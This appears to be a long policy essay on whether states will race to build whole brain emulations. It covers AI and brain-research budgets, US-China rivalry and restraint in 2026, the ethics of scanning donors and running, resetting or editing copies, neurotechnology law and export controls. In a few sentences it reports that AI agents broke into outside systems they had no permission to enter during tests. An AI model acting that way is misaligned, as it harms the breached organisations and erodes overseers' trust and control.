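| Genesis Mission, commitments in its first year | Over $5 billion, plus $2.5 billion in computing and other help | About 15 federal agencies, plus companies |
| BRAIN Initiative, fiscal 2026 | $429 million | Public |
| MICrONS, per year | About $20 million | Public |
| Research specifically on emulation, worldwide, per year | Low tens of millions | Mixed |

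At that rate, the four companies spend the BRAIN Initiative's annual budget about every five hours. Their planned 2026 spending is more than twice the cost of a $300 billion crash program for emulation.

The gap between the public budgets is much smaller. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work at the department, slightly more than the BRAIN Initiative received in 2026. Counting military and intelligence spending on AI would widen the gap, but most of the money in the AI race is private.

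### Rivalry and restraint in 2026

The best-known call for a government crash program is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the report's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

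Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* considers what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. The winner could threaten its rivals, hack their programs, share the technology, or enjoy faster economic growth until they caught up. According to the essay, a government would be unlikely to take the aggressive options, and without them the lead would run out. The same question applies to emulation, because the dominance premise assumes the first owner would do something drastic before its rivals had emulations too.

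The Genesis Mission drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project when it began, but its resources are spread much more thinly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists work on fusion, geothermal energy, rare earths, enzymes and particle accelerators. None of the 12 projects maps brains or attempts to build AGI. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding".

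Official language is much more ambitious than the budget. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race and intends to win it. No comparable American document names emulation as a goal.

China's part in the race is less clear. Its 2017 plan sought a first-mover advantage in AI, but *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* suggests that only one side has been racing for AGI. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a contest for customers. It finds that China distributes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The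 committee has an interest in presenting China as a threat, but the models are public. A state can evidently compete in AI by giving some of its work away, which fits poorly with the Manhattan Project as a model for technology races.

Several leading companies also slowed down in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week August pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive then called on the industry to slow down, companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On September 29, executives signed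 a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The two governments have talked as well as competed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI by November. The dialogue's aims include sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi met in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The United States still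 restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter controls.

So far the restraint is mostly voluntary or unwritten, and it might not last if either side made a sudden breakthrough. Still, it shows that rivals can race and negotiate at the same time. A future emulation race might look similar, with companies doing most of the work and governments competing over equipment while they discuss accidents.

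### The case that emulations would come too late and cost too much

A state that expects AI to provide the prize first has little reason to pay for emulation as well. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes this argument in the most detail. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while Schons does not expect even a generic human emulation until the late 2040s. The essay estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, an emulation would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. AI could trace neurons almost for free, but neurons grown for experiments would need one to three months to mature.

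An emulation would then have to compete with AI for work. The essay estimates that running one would take about 20,000 H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour. It also estimates that the chips could run an emulation at up to five times human speed, so an hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000-40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional, at about $200 an hour. The essay expects a similar gap between emulations and AI, because AI could transform the economy only if its work cost no more than roughly what people charge. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250-2,500 copies of a current leading AI model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips.

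The price gap might be temporary. The essay cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that matching the brain's cognitive work takes about 10^15 operations a second, 300 to 1,000 times less than the essay's figure for a detailed emulation. If engineers could compress an emulation that far, and its memory shrank in proportion, it would cost about $40-130 an hour, less than the professional. But according to the essay, nobody knows how much compression is possible. A compressed copy might imitate someone for a few seconds but lose the way that person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months, which is much of what makes an expert worth copying.

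A better reply is that a government might pay far more for an emulation of a weapons designer whose loyalty it had tested for 30 years than for AI, especially after a year in which AI agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter. The essay answers that people have much more experience testing AI than testing emulations, and that small copying errors could leave the copy "effectively drunk or insane". The government could also keep employing the living designer, with AI as an assistant, which seems better than an emulation for most work. The exception is a task that needs many copies of one rare person and that the government will not trust to AI.

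The argument about timing is partly circular. The essay accepts that AI-scale spending would bring emulation forward, but considers such spending unlikely before AGI arrives. The lack of a race is therefore both one reason emulation is distant and one result of that distance. A large program could in principle change this, but it would have to overtake an AI industry that is already far ahead, and money alone would not quickly supply the missing measurements of how neurons behave.

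### Testing the explanations

Emulation's late arrival is only one possible reason why states aren't racing to develop it. Six explanations are worth comparing, and each predicts something outsiders can look for.

| Explanation | What should be visible if it is the main reason |
|---|---|
| Deep learning pays at every step, but a partial emulation does not | Investors fund the parts of neurotechnology that can already be sold |
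| Progress in deep learning is easy to measure | States fund other distant technologies if they can track progress |
| Private capital carries the cost of AI | Governments hesitate to pay large sums even for AI |
| People expect advanced AI much sooner | Emulation attracted more state interest before deep learning took off |
| Officials find emulation absurd | Officials leave it out even when they discuss brain research as strategy |
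| A race exists but is hidden | Large microscope orders, or specialists who stop publishing |

The first prediction holds up well. Neuralink, whose implants could become medical products, raised $600 million in one round, about 170 times what Eon raised in its first major one. AI companies can sell each new model while they build the next. Eon's emulated fly may be a step toward a mouse, but nobody has a use for it in the meantime.

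Governments fund some technologies that have produced few products so far, so a lack of early products can't be the only reason states stay away from emulation. China's five-year plan lists fusion power and quantum computing among its industries of the future, and the Genesis Mission supports both. Physicists in these fields know roughly what has to improve and can measure their progress. Emulation has no such measure yet. Competition over neuron counts in brain-sized simulations has not led to a crash program, so having a number to compete over isn't enough if it doesn't track something valuable.

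Congress has been reluctant to pay even for AI, as the third explanation predicts. A government that rejects $1.2 billion for a technology it says it must dominate would be unlikely to approve $15 billion a year for emulation. But this explanation is closely tied to the first, because private investors fund AI in the expectation of selling it. The spending comparison therefore can't separate the effect of early revenue from that of private capital.

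The timing suggests that the expected arrival of advanced AI was not the original reason states stayed out of emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, four years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, and no state is known to have started an emulation program then either. When scientists turned against the original aim of Europe's Human Brain Project, they did not argue that AI had made it unnecessary. Advanced AI now gives states another reason to stay out. It may also have reduced interest in studying the brain to build better software, since ordinary deep learning systems can now learn many tasks from a few examples, which is close to what IARPA hoped to achieve with MICrONS.

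It is harder to tell whether officials have rejected emulation or never seriously considered it. The American staff paper on brain-computer interfaces discusses soldiers, drones and Chinese competition without mentioning emulation. The ten chapter titles in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include one on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to models, and none on brain research. Officials would leave emulation out whether they thought it was absurd or had studied it and concluded that AI would come first. An internal assessment could show which is true, if one became public.

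The apparent absurdity of brain emulation is also a poor explanation for the lack of small programs, because American agencies funded remote viewing for two decades. It might still prevent a large program. Official attitudes can change quickly, as the White House's adoption of "Super Intelligence" shows. Politicians could see for themselves that AI was improving, and a convincing mouse emulation might likewise lead them to take brain copying seriously.

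The last explanation is that states are already racing in secret. This is possible only on a small scale, because a program large enough to scan human brains would probably have left traces by now.

Early revenue and private capital therefore explain most of the difference in scale between AI and brain mapping. Governments probably hold back mainly because nobody can yet show them that more money would reliably lead to a working emulation. Expecting AI to come first gives them more reason to wait.

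### What could redirect the race

A lasting international limit on AI that exempted emulation would do the most to change these reasons, because states that still wanted machine experts would have to look elsewhere. The essay on the AI transition treats this as the best case for investing in emulation, but gives only about a 1 percent chance that countries would agree on such a moratorium and that emulations would also be useful.

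The limit would have to last long enough. If it has the same chance of collapsing every year and lasts L years on average, the chance that it is still in force when an emulation is ready after T years is

exp(−T/L)

A limit that lasted five years on average would have an 82 percent chance of outlasting a one-year emulation project. But a project could finish in one year only if very advanced AI already existed and the limit allowed scientists to use it. A project that took 20 years without such help would have less than a 2 percent chance of finishing before the limit ended. Even if the limit lasted 40 years on average, that chance would be only 61 percent.

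The effect of an AI treaty on emulation would also depend on its wording. A ban on training powerful AI models might not cover emulation, since an emulation gets its structure from a brain scan rather than from training. A cap on computing power would restrict both, because each emulation would need thousands of chips. If a treaty covered only AI, a state looking for a way around it could present emulation research as medicine, and would have a stronger motive for secrecy than any state has today.

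American politics makes a binding limit difficult for now. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and about 259 House seats in November 2026, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump opposes any international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. Tighter chip controls would intensify the rivalry with China, but Wiblin thinks they could pass and might strengthen the American position in negotiating a treaty to limit it.

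A stall in deep learning would have a less direct effect. Investors might decide that the brain contains something their systems lack, but they would probably look first for general principles, as China's brain-inspired AI programs already do. That is much cheaper than copying a person. A stall could also help emulation by leaving large data centers short of profitable work, which would make computing cheap for anyone with a good scan and a model of how neurons change. Companies that planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 evidently did not expect a stall soon.

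AI could also make brain mapping cheap. The essay estimates that, with superintelligent AI to remove the other bottlenecks, about $10 billion of equipment might be enough to scan a human brain as fast as the chemistry allows. In the earlier worked decision, a $300 billion program made sense only if a lead had more than a 12 percent chance of being decisive. With the other figures unchanged, a $10 billion program makes sense if that chance is above 0.4 percent. A state that had rejected emulation as too expensive might reconsider.

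But the AI that made the scan cheap could also do much of the work the state wanted an emulation for. If its arrival cut the chance of a decisive lead from 12 percent to below 0.4 percent, more than a factor of 30, the cheaper program would be no more attractive than the expensive one. A state might then want emulation mainly for what AI could not supply, such as the private memories of a particular person. Intelligence agencies would want those memories, but that is a reason to copy selected people, not to race for the first copy of anyone.

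## Safety and ethics shortcuts a race would encourage

Race models predict that close rivals will give up some safety to win, but they represent safety as a single number. In an emulation program, safety would involve separate jobs, such as getting a donor's consent, testing the method on animals, and looking after copies that go wrong. Some of these could take decades and others only weeks, so people rushing to finish would be much more tempted to skip the slow ones.

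Nobody has run such a program, so the savings in the table are rough guesses, based where possible on the engineering estimates.

| Shortcut | Careful procedure | Time a racer might save |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a chosen expert before she dies naturally | Free consent, an independent adviser, preservation only after death | 25 years or more for one healthy person, little if many donors would do |
| Go straight from a mouse to a human | Emulate a larger mammal and test it | 2-5 years |
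| Keep restarting faulty copies | Stop at signs of distress and find the cause | About 4 years over 50 versions |
| Reset or edit copies without asking | Ask each copy, keep an unedited backup, test edits for months | Up to three-quarters of the time on routine work, and months per edit |
| Protect stored minds poorly | Encrypted machines, a record of every copy, outside security tests | Perhaps 1-2 years |

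### Consent to a scan that kills

Mapping a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* likens this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A donor would need to know that the odds look poor. Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median 40 percent chance that even a perfectly preserved brain could yield an emulation with its owner's long-term memories. The donor would also need to know what the state planned to do with the copies of her.

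A careful program would wait for its donor to die of natural causes. If it wanted a particular weapons designer who was 55 and healthy, it might have to wait 25 years or more. The wait would be short if any of 1,000 willing experts would do. At a death rate of 0.5 percent a year, about five would die each year, and a team standing by could probably preserve one or two of their brains in time. A program would therefore have a strong motive to kill a donor only if it insisted on a particular person.

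Subtler pressure seems more likely. Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of losing its blood supply, so a program might ask a terminally ill scientist to let it preserve her brain a few weeks before she would otherwise die. She might sincerely agree, but in a secret program she couldn't consult an outside doctor or lawyer, and she would hear the risks explained by people who wanted her brain.

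### The plutonium injections

Doctors on the Manhattan Project faced a similar temptation. They wanted to know how quickly the human body excretes plutonium, so that they could estimate from a worker's urine how much he had absorbed. Results from animal tests had varied by species. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients in Tennessee, New York, Illinois and California.

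In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and other cases. In its 1995 report, the committee found that the doctors did not expect the injections to help the patients, and that the patients did not know what they were receiving, with one possible exception. The doctors had mostly looked for people unlikely to live long, but some of the diagnoses were wrong and several patients lived for decades. In 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The committee recommended that the government apologize to the families and compensate them.

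Most of the injections took place after Japan surrendered, so wartime urgency explains only how they began. Secrecy let them continue, as it did with MKULTRA's drug tests. An emulation program would also look for dying patients, and its doctors could cite its classified purpose as a reason not to explain themselves.

### From a mouse to a person

Emulating a macaque before a person would add little scanning time once a program had equipment for human brains. If scanning time is proportional to the number of neurons, microscopes that could image a human brain in a year could image a macaque's in about four weeks. Most of the delay would come from training the animals, correcting the model and checking the results, which might take two to five years.

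Slow computers would make the checks take much longer. Feng's model at Fudan University took two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. At that speed, observing an emulated monkey for a week of its own time would take 2.3 years. A manager could cut the test to one hour of the monkey's time, which would take five days, but might then miss faults in sleep or learning that appear later, and discover them only in the first human copy.

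Emulated animals might suffer too. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers assume an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the living one, and avoid doing anything to it that would be cruel to do to the original. Sandberg told Live Science that this might mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Both precautions make the emulation less like the animal, so a laboratory would have to remove them for at least some of its tests.

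A program can't avoid the problem by replacing living animals with emulations from the start. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which Sandberg noted that researchers would first need accurate emulations, and would probably have to experiment on living animals to get them. Skipping macaques would spare some monkeys but shift the risk to a person.

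### Copies that might suffer

The first human emulations will probably have faults. Sandberg warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, and that researchers would have a duty to care for them. Today's brain models leave out many of the chemicals that adjust the brain's activity, including its natural painkillers. An emulation with working pain pathways but without those chemicals might suffer more than the original person ever did.

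A careful program would decide in advance which patterns of activity count as distress, stop any copy that showed them, and find the cause before starting another. If 50 versions were faulty and each review took four weeks, the reviews would take almost four years in total, and a racing program could avoid that delay by skipping them and starting each new version the same day.

The harm from carelessness also depends on the computer's speed. If a copy ran 120 times slower than a person, staff would have 20 hours to notice ten minutes of distress. If it ran a thousand times faster than a person, a technician who left it alone for an hour would leave it alone for six weeks of its own time.

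Sandberg also argues that if doctors may not withdraw life support from a person in the same condition as a damaged emulation, researchers may not stop the emulation either. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he foresees "a large number of emulation 'patients'" using up resources with no realistic hope of a cure. At today's prices, running 20 of them at human speed would cost $4.4-13.2 billion a year, nearly as much as a crash program at the high end. Pausing them would be far cheaper, since each would fit on 34 to 100 large hard drives, but Sandberg isn't sure whether researchers may store a damaged copy while they try to make a better one.

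The philosopher Thomas Metzinger opposes any attempt to create conscious machines. He compares the first ones to infants deliberately engineered to have mental disabilities. The machines would suffer from their defects, he argues, and nobody would represent them on an ethics committee. Sandberg favors going ahead, but with precautions, and Inverse quotes him as saying that "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses".

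### The view that emulations feel nothing

Some philosophers think an emulation could not suffer, because computing what a brain does is different from having a brain, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites a version of this view from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in which consciousness might depend on how living neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, software that reproduced only the pattern of firing could behave exactly like the donor and feel nothing. Deleting that software would wrong nobody, although killing the donor to make it would still wrong the donor.

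Functionalists disagree. They think a state is pain because of the role it plays in a mind, such as making a person pull away and remember the danger, so a computer that fully reproduced that role would reproduce the pain. Sandberg thinks there will be no easy way to prove who is right. He suggests that researchers may learn something relevant once they can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain. But a faithful copy of someone who says she is conscious would say the same, whether or not it felt anything.

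He advises assuming that emulations can suffer, because that mistake would do less harm than the opposite one. Someone who thought there was only a 10 percent chance that copies feel anything would still have to weigh the distress of 1,000 copies as heavily as that of 100 people. But the precaution is burdensome, so a racing government would have an obvious motive to decide that its copies felt nothing, and in a secret program few people would be able to object.

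### Copying, resetting and editing

Chomanski illustrates the owner's power with a thought experiment. A genie offers a man named Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a life it would otherwise never have. The child will probably have a decent life, but will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its personality, moods and intelligence, or kill it, at any time. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, whether he may accept depends on what restrains him. A state that owned an emulation would hold the same power, and winning the race would give it a reason to use that power.

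Resetting would be the easiest way to use that power. A person who works 2,000 hours a year is off duty for the other 6,760. A program could run a rested copy for eight hours, delete it, and start again from the same saved state. By repeating this around the clock, it could do a year's routine work in under three months at human speed. This would be much less useful for research, because each reset would erase what the copy had learned. Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths" and thinks they may be less bad than ordinary death, since most of the person survives in the backup, though a copy that knew it would be deleted might disagree.

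If a copied weapons designer refused to work, engineers could try to weaken her doubts by editing her and then run her again, which could be faster than persuading her. A careful team would ask her first, keep an unedited backup, and watch the edited copy for months, because an afternoon of tests might not reveal a change in judgment or conscience. The donor's consent would not be enough, because the copy might remember agreeing to the program and still change her mind on learning what the work was.

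Chomanski doubts that a single official protector would solve this. Licensing bodies can come under the control of the people they license, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. He would let emulations earn money and buy protection from competing agencies, or choose which country to belong to. Each agency would want to find mistreated emulations because they might become customers. He concedes that secrecy would be an obstacle, but suggests agencies could look for hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. But they would struggle to tell an emulation's power use from an AI data center's.

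### Stolen minds and the case for openness

Someone who stole a saved emulation could question it and restart it from the same point whenever a line of questioning failed. Sandberg wants emulations to have strict privacy, and legal protection for or ownership of the hardware they run on, which is in effect their body. He also suggests encrypting emulations or running them on tamper-resistant machines.

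Such protection takes time to build and slows later work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist, said that engineers could build computers that were encrypted all the way down, but that nobody did because they were inconvenient. Changing how such a system processes data may require redesigning its encryption too. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, which makes such protection easier. A racing state would probably still spend something on security to stop a rival from stealing its lead, but it would have much less reason to protect its emulations from its own staff.

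Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in 2014 that openness would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. Published code lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also helps anyone who can steal a brain scan and enough computing time to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg thought some arguments suggested that computers could be secured, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free software. AI agents broke into several organizations' systems in 2026, which is a reason to be less confident that computers can be secured.

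A government could defend a crash program by citing their view that emulation would be safer if it arrived while computers were slow, but many of the fast computers they worried about now exist. They also suggested, with less confidence, that scanning brains before fully understanding them might be safer because there would be more emulations at the start. A larger and more varied group would presumably be harder for one owner to dominate. But scientists who don't yet know what to measure could destroy donors' brains for nothing.

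A secret program would lose outside checks whether or not computers can be made secure. If they can, secrecy would add little safety, and the program would give up reviewers who might spot a bad model or a distressed copy. If they can't, hiding the code might keep it from some thieves, but nobody independent would test the emulations or question how the program treated them. Secrecy might also fail to keep out the thieves who matter most, as it did when Soviet spies got into Los Alamos.

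### Harm from partial results

A program could also do harm before it had copied anyone. The critic who made the 2026 case against emulation research expects AI developers to use partial results, such as discoveries about how neurons learn and how circuits produce intelligence, long before a whole emulation exists. These might lead to a more capable AI that uses some of the brain's methods but has none of a person's values. The critic thinks that solving 5 to 95 percent of the problem would do more harm than good, and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

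He doubts that secrecy would prevent this. Staff change jobs, and merely learning that a method works can help others reproduce it. He points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that already hopes to find the brain's core algorithm. But nobody has shown that a partial emulation would improve today's AI, and AI developers have made much progress with very little help from neuroscience. The danger depends on whether the brain learns in a way that AI developers have not found by other means.

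One reply defends mapping the brain without trying to work out its learning rules. A connectome is a snapshot that at best shows what an animal knows, so it reveals little about how the animal learns. Scientists have also studied small patches of cortex for decades, so a map of the whole brain would add little about how each patch works. Simulating the wiring without understanding it would also be hopelessly slow. Even a fast modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed if it simulates every transistor.

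The same defender thinks brain maps could make AI safer by helping scientists understand innate drives such as compassion. He estimates that a few thousand small groups of neurons produce these drives and that researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, but a connectome could show researchers where to look first.

The critic and the defender agree about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, which the critic says are the main subject of his argument. Mapping a brain would not by itself give a state a working emulation of an engineer, so a racing program would also have to study how neurons learn. Publishing everything would hand those discoveries to AI developers, which complicates the case for openness. A government could release its brain maps and keep the learning rules secret, but outsiders could not then check the part of the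 emulation most likely to be wrong.

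## Neurotechnology rules as a possible brake

A law could forbid some of the shortcuts that a race would encourage, such as scanning a donor without proper consent or editing a copy against its will. Several governments and international bodies have adopted rules on neurotechnology since 2019, but mainly for devices that read or stimulate living brains. A state could carry out most of an emulation program without breaking these rules.

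### Five sets of rules

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that states can base national policies on. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) isn't legally binding either, although the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, expects its members to do their utmost to follow it. The *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), from China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, are also non-binding.

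Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Pluribus News reports that five American states have laws on neural data (Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and, since May 2026, Vermont) and that a Delaware bill had passed but still needed the governor's signature.

| Rules | Binding? | Military and secret work | Tissue from the dead | A running emulation | Change in 2026 |
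|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | No | Promotes peaceful use, without inspections | Not in the official summary | Not in the official summary | No binding follow-up known |
| OECD | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Emulate" appears in a definition, but copies get no rights | None known |
| Chile | Yes | No known exemption, but untested | Probably not | Untested | Detailed bill still in Congress in April |
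| US states | Yes | Mostly cover companies, not federal agencies | Mostly not | Not mentioned | Vermont's law |
| China | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None known |

These rules would do little to stop a military program. A January 2026 brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions lists "peaceful use" among the Recommendation's aims, along with limits on social control and surveillance of mental states. But UNESCO has no inspectors to send to military laboratories, and in July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the organization at the end of 2026. China does not belong to the OECD. The Chinese guidelines come from a body under the Communist Party, which also commands the army, so the Party could apply them to military laboratories.

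American state laws have a narrower purpose. Most of these efforts amend consumer privacy laws, according to Collins (2026) in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*. States generally can't regulate federal agencies, so a Pentagon laboratory in Colorado could ignore Colorado's law.

The rules also may not cover the scan of a preserved brain. Montana's law covers information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). A preserved brain has no activity to measure, and a connectome records its structure. The OECD and UNESCO definitions of brain data include structure, so a donor's connectome might qualify, but the OECD does not say whether protection continues after death.

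Older laws fill only part of this gap. American regulations on human research define a human subject as a living individual. Donation laws require consent from the donor or, after death, usually from the family, but a family might agree to "brain research" without realizing that scientists hoped to run a copy of their relative.

The Chinese guidelines are one useful model. They require researchers to show that an interface is safe and effective, including in large animals, before testing it on people, and to let participants withdraw unconditionally at any stage. A similar rule for emulation would stop a program from going straight from a mouse to a person, and would also raise the question of whether a copy could withdraw.

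No existing neurotechnology rule settles whether its protections extend to emulations. The OECD defines neurotechnology to include devices and procedures that "emulate" people's neural systems, but its principles protect patients, research participants and users. Carey's *Law No. 21,383* (2021) summarizes Chile's constitutional amendment as concerning the use of technology "on people", and no court has had to decide whether an emulation is a person.

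Vermont's law comes closest. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives each individual a right to protection from unauthorized "alterations in mental functions critical to personality", which fairly describes editing a copied engineer until she agrees to work. But it does not define "individual", and leaves proposed definitions to a report due in January 2027. It also has no penalties. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reported in February that the bill would let people sue, but the version the governor signed in May does not.

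Chile has gone further in enforcing its rules. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset. The next year Chile's public health agency decided that the headset was not a medical device and so fell outside its usual authority. A bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. Unlike the senator, who knew that he had used the headset and who had made it, people whose brains a secret program had recorded would not know that they had reason to sue, or whom to sue.

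### Export controls and standards

Some neurotechnology rules are meant to slow a rival. The US Commerce Department has considered export controls on brain-computer interfaces since 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021) asked whether interfaces could give the United States or an adversary "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage". Companies and other respondents had already warned that if the United States acted alone, research would move to countries without such controls. One cited the damage that tighter controls had done to the American commercial satellite industry.

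Interface makers repeated the warning at a government conference in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brain-implant companies balk at moves to regulate their nascent tech* (2023), the head of Blackrock Neurotech said losing access to Chinese chip factories would "break its neck", referring to the young industry. The department has not announced a general control on interfaces. In June 2026 it sent a rule on "critical technologies" to the White House for review, but the description in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) does not mention interfaces.

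For now, American controls on neurotechnology depend mainly on the buyer. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* describes an August 2026 settlement with Plexon, a Texas company that makes equipment for recording neurons. The government alleged that Plexon had sold eight systems, worth about $180,000, to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences without a license. The academy had been on a trade blacklist since December 2021, partly over research on "purported brain-control weaponry". Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty but will not have to pay it if it passes an audit and commits no further violations for five years.

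This case shows that the United States already treats some ordinary neuroscience equipment as sensitive in military hands. It also shows the limits of the blacklist, since the sales continued for a year and a half. A state that bought through a civilian university would be harder to catch.

A rule written for AI may affect emulation more. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, from November 2026, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will give a Chinese company computing power above 12 million on the government's performance scale. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. One human emulation would need at least 16 times as many just to hold its synapses in memory. A Chinese company would struggle to rent enough restricted chips abroad to run even one emulation,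 but the rule would not stop the Chinese government from using a domestic machine such as LineShine.

China has its own export controls. In October 2026 it proposed banning or licensing exports of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI and five in biomedicine, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Neither country's controls limit what its own laboratories may do, so they could change who leads an emulation race without making anyone more careful.

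Technical standards can also serve both safety and commercial interests. The international committee that writes standards for brain-computer interfaces began work in 2022. China's standards agency is its secretariat, which organizes meetings and manages drafts, while the member countries vote. Common safety tests would protect patients everywhere, but a country's companies would save money and reach foreign markets sooner if they already used the chosen data format. That advantage would fit China's plan to have globally influential interface companies by 2030.

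A standard for testing emulated animals could be more useful than standards for interfaces, which nobody could use to learn how to copy a brain. A testing standard would make a claim like Eon's easier to check, and governments would have less reason to panic over a rival's emulated mouse if the mouse had not passed an agreed test.

### Cloning and genome editing

No one has had a chance to break a rule on emulation, so the best evidence comes from governments' attempts to restrict other technologies before those were practical. Restrictions on reproductive cloning, which would create a child with the same genes as an existing person, seem to have worked. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult's cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning the following month, and by January 1998 European countries were signing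 a treaty against it. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration on human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34, after a dispute over cloning embryos for research. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person.

The norm probably explains only part of the restraint on human cloning. Dolly was the one lamb born from 277 reconstructed embryos. In 2018 Poo's institute in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques, which had taken 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers. Human cloning at that rate would cause many failed pregnancies, and a government would gain almost nothing from it. The clone of a weapons designer would be a baby who knew no physics and might choose another career, whereas an emulation is supposed to preserve what the designer has learned.

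Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways later generations can inherit, is a less encouraging case. China's health ministry had prohibited it in fertility treatment since 2003, and the organizers of a 2015 international summit called it irresponsible to proceed at that time. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, but none spoke out publicly.

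The reaction was stronger than the original rule. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos in 2019, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. The norm didn't stop He Jiankui, but governments then upheld it because they had no strong reason to defend him.

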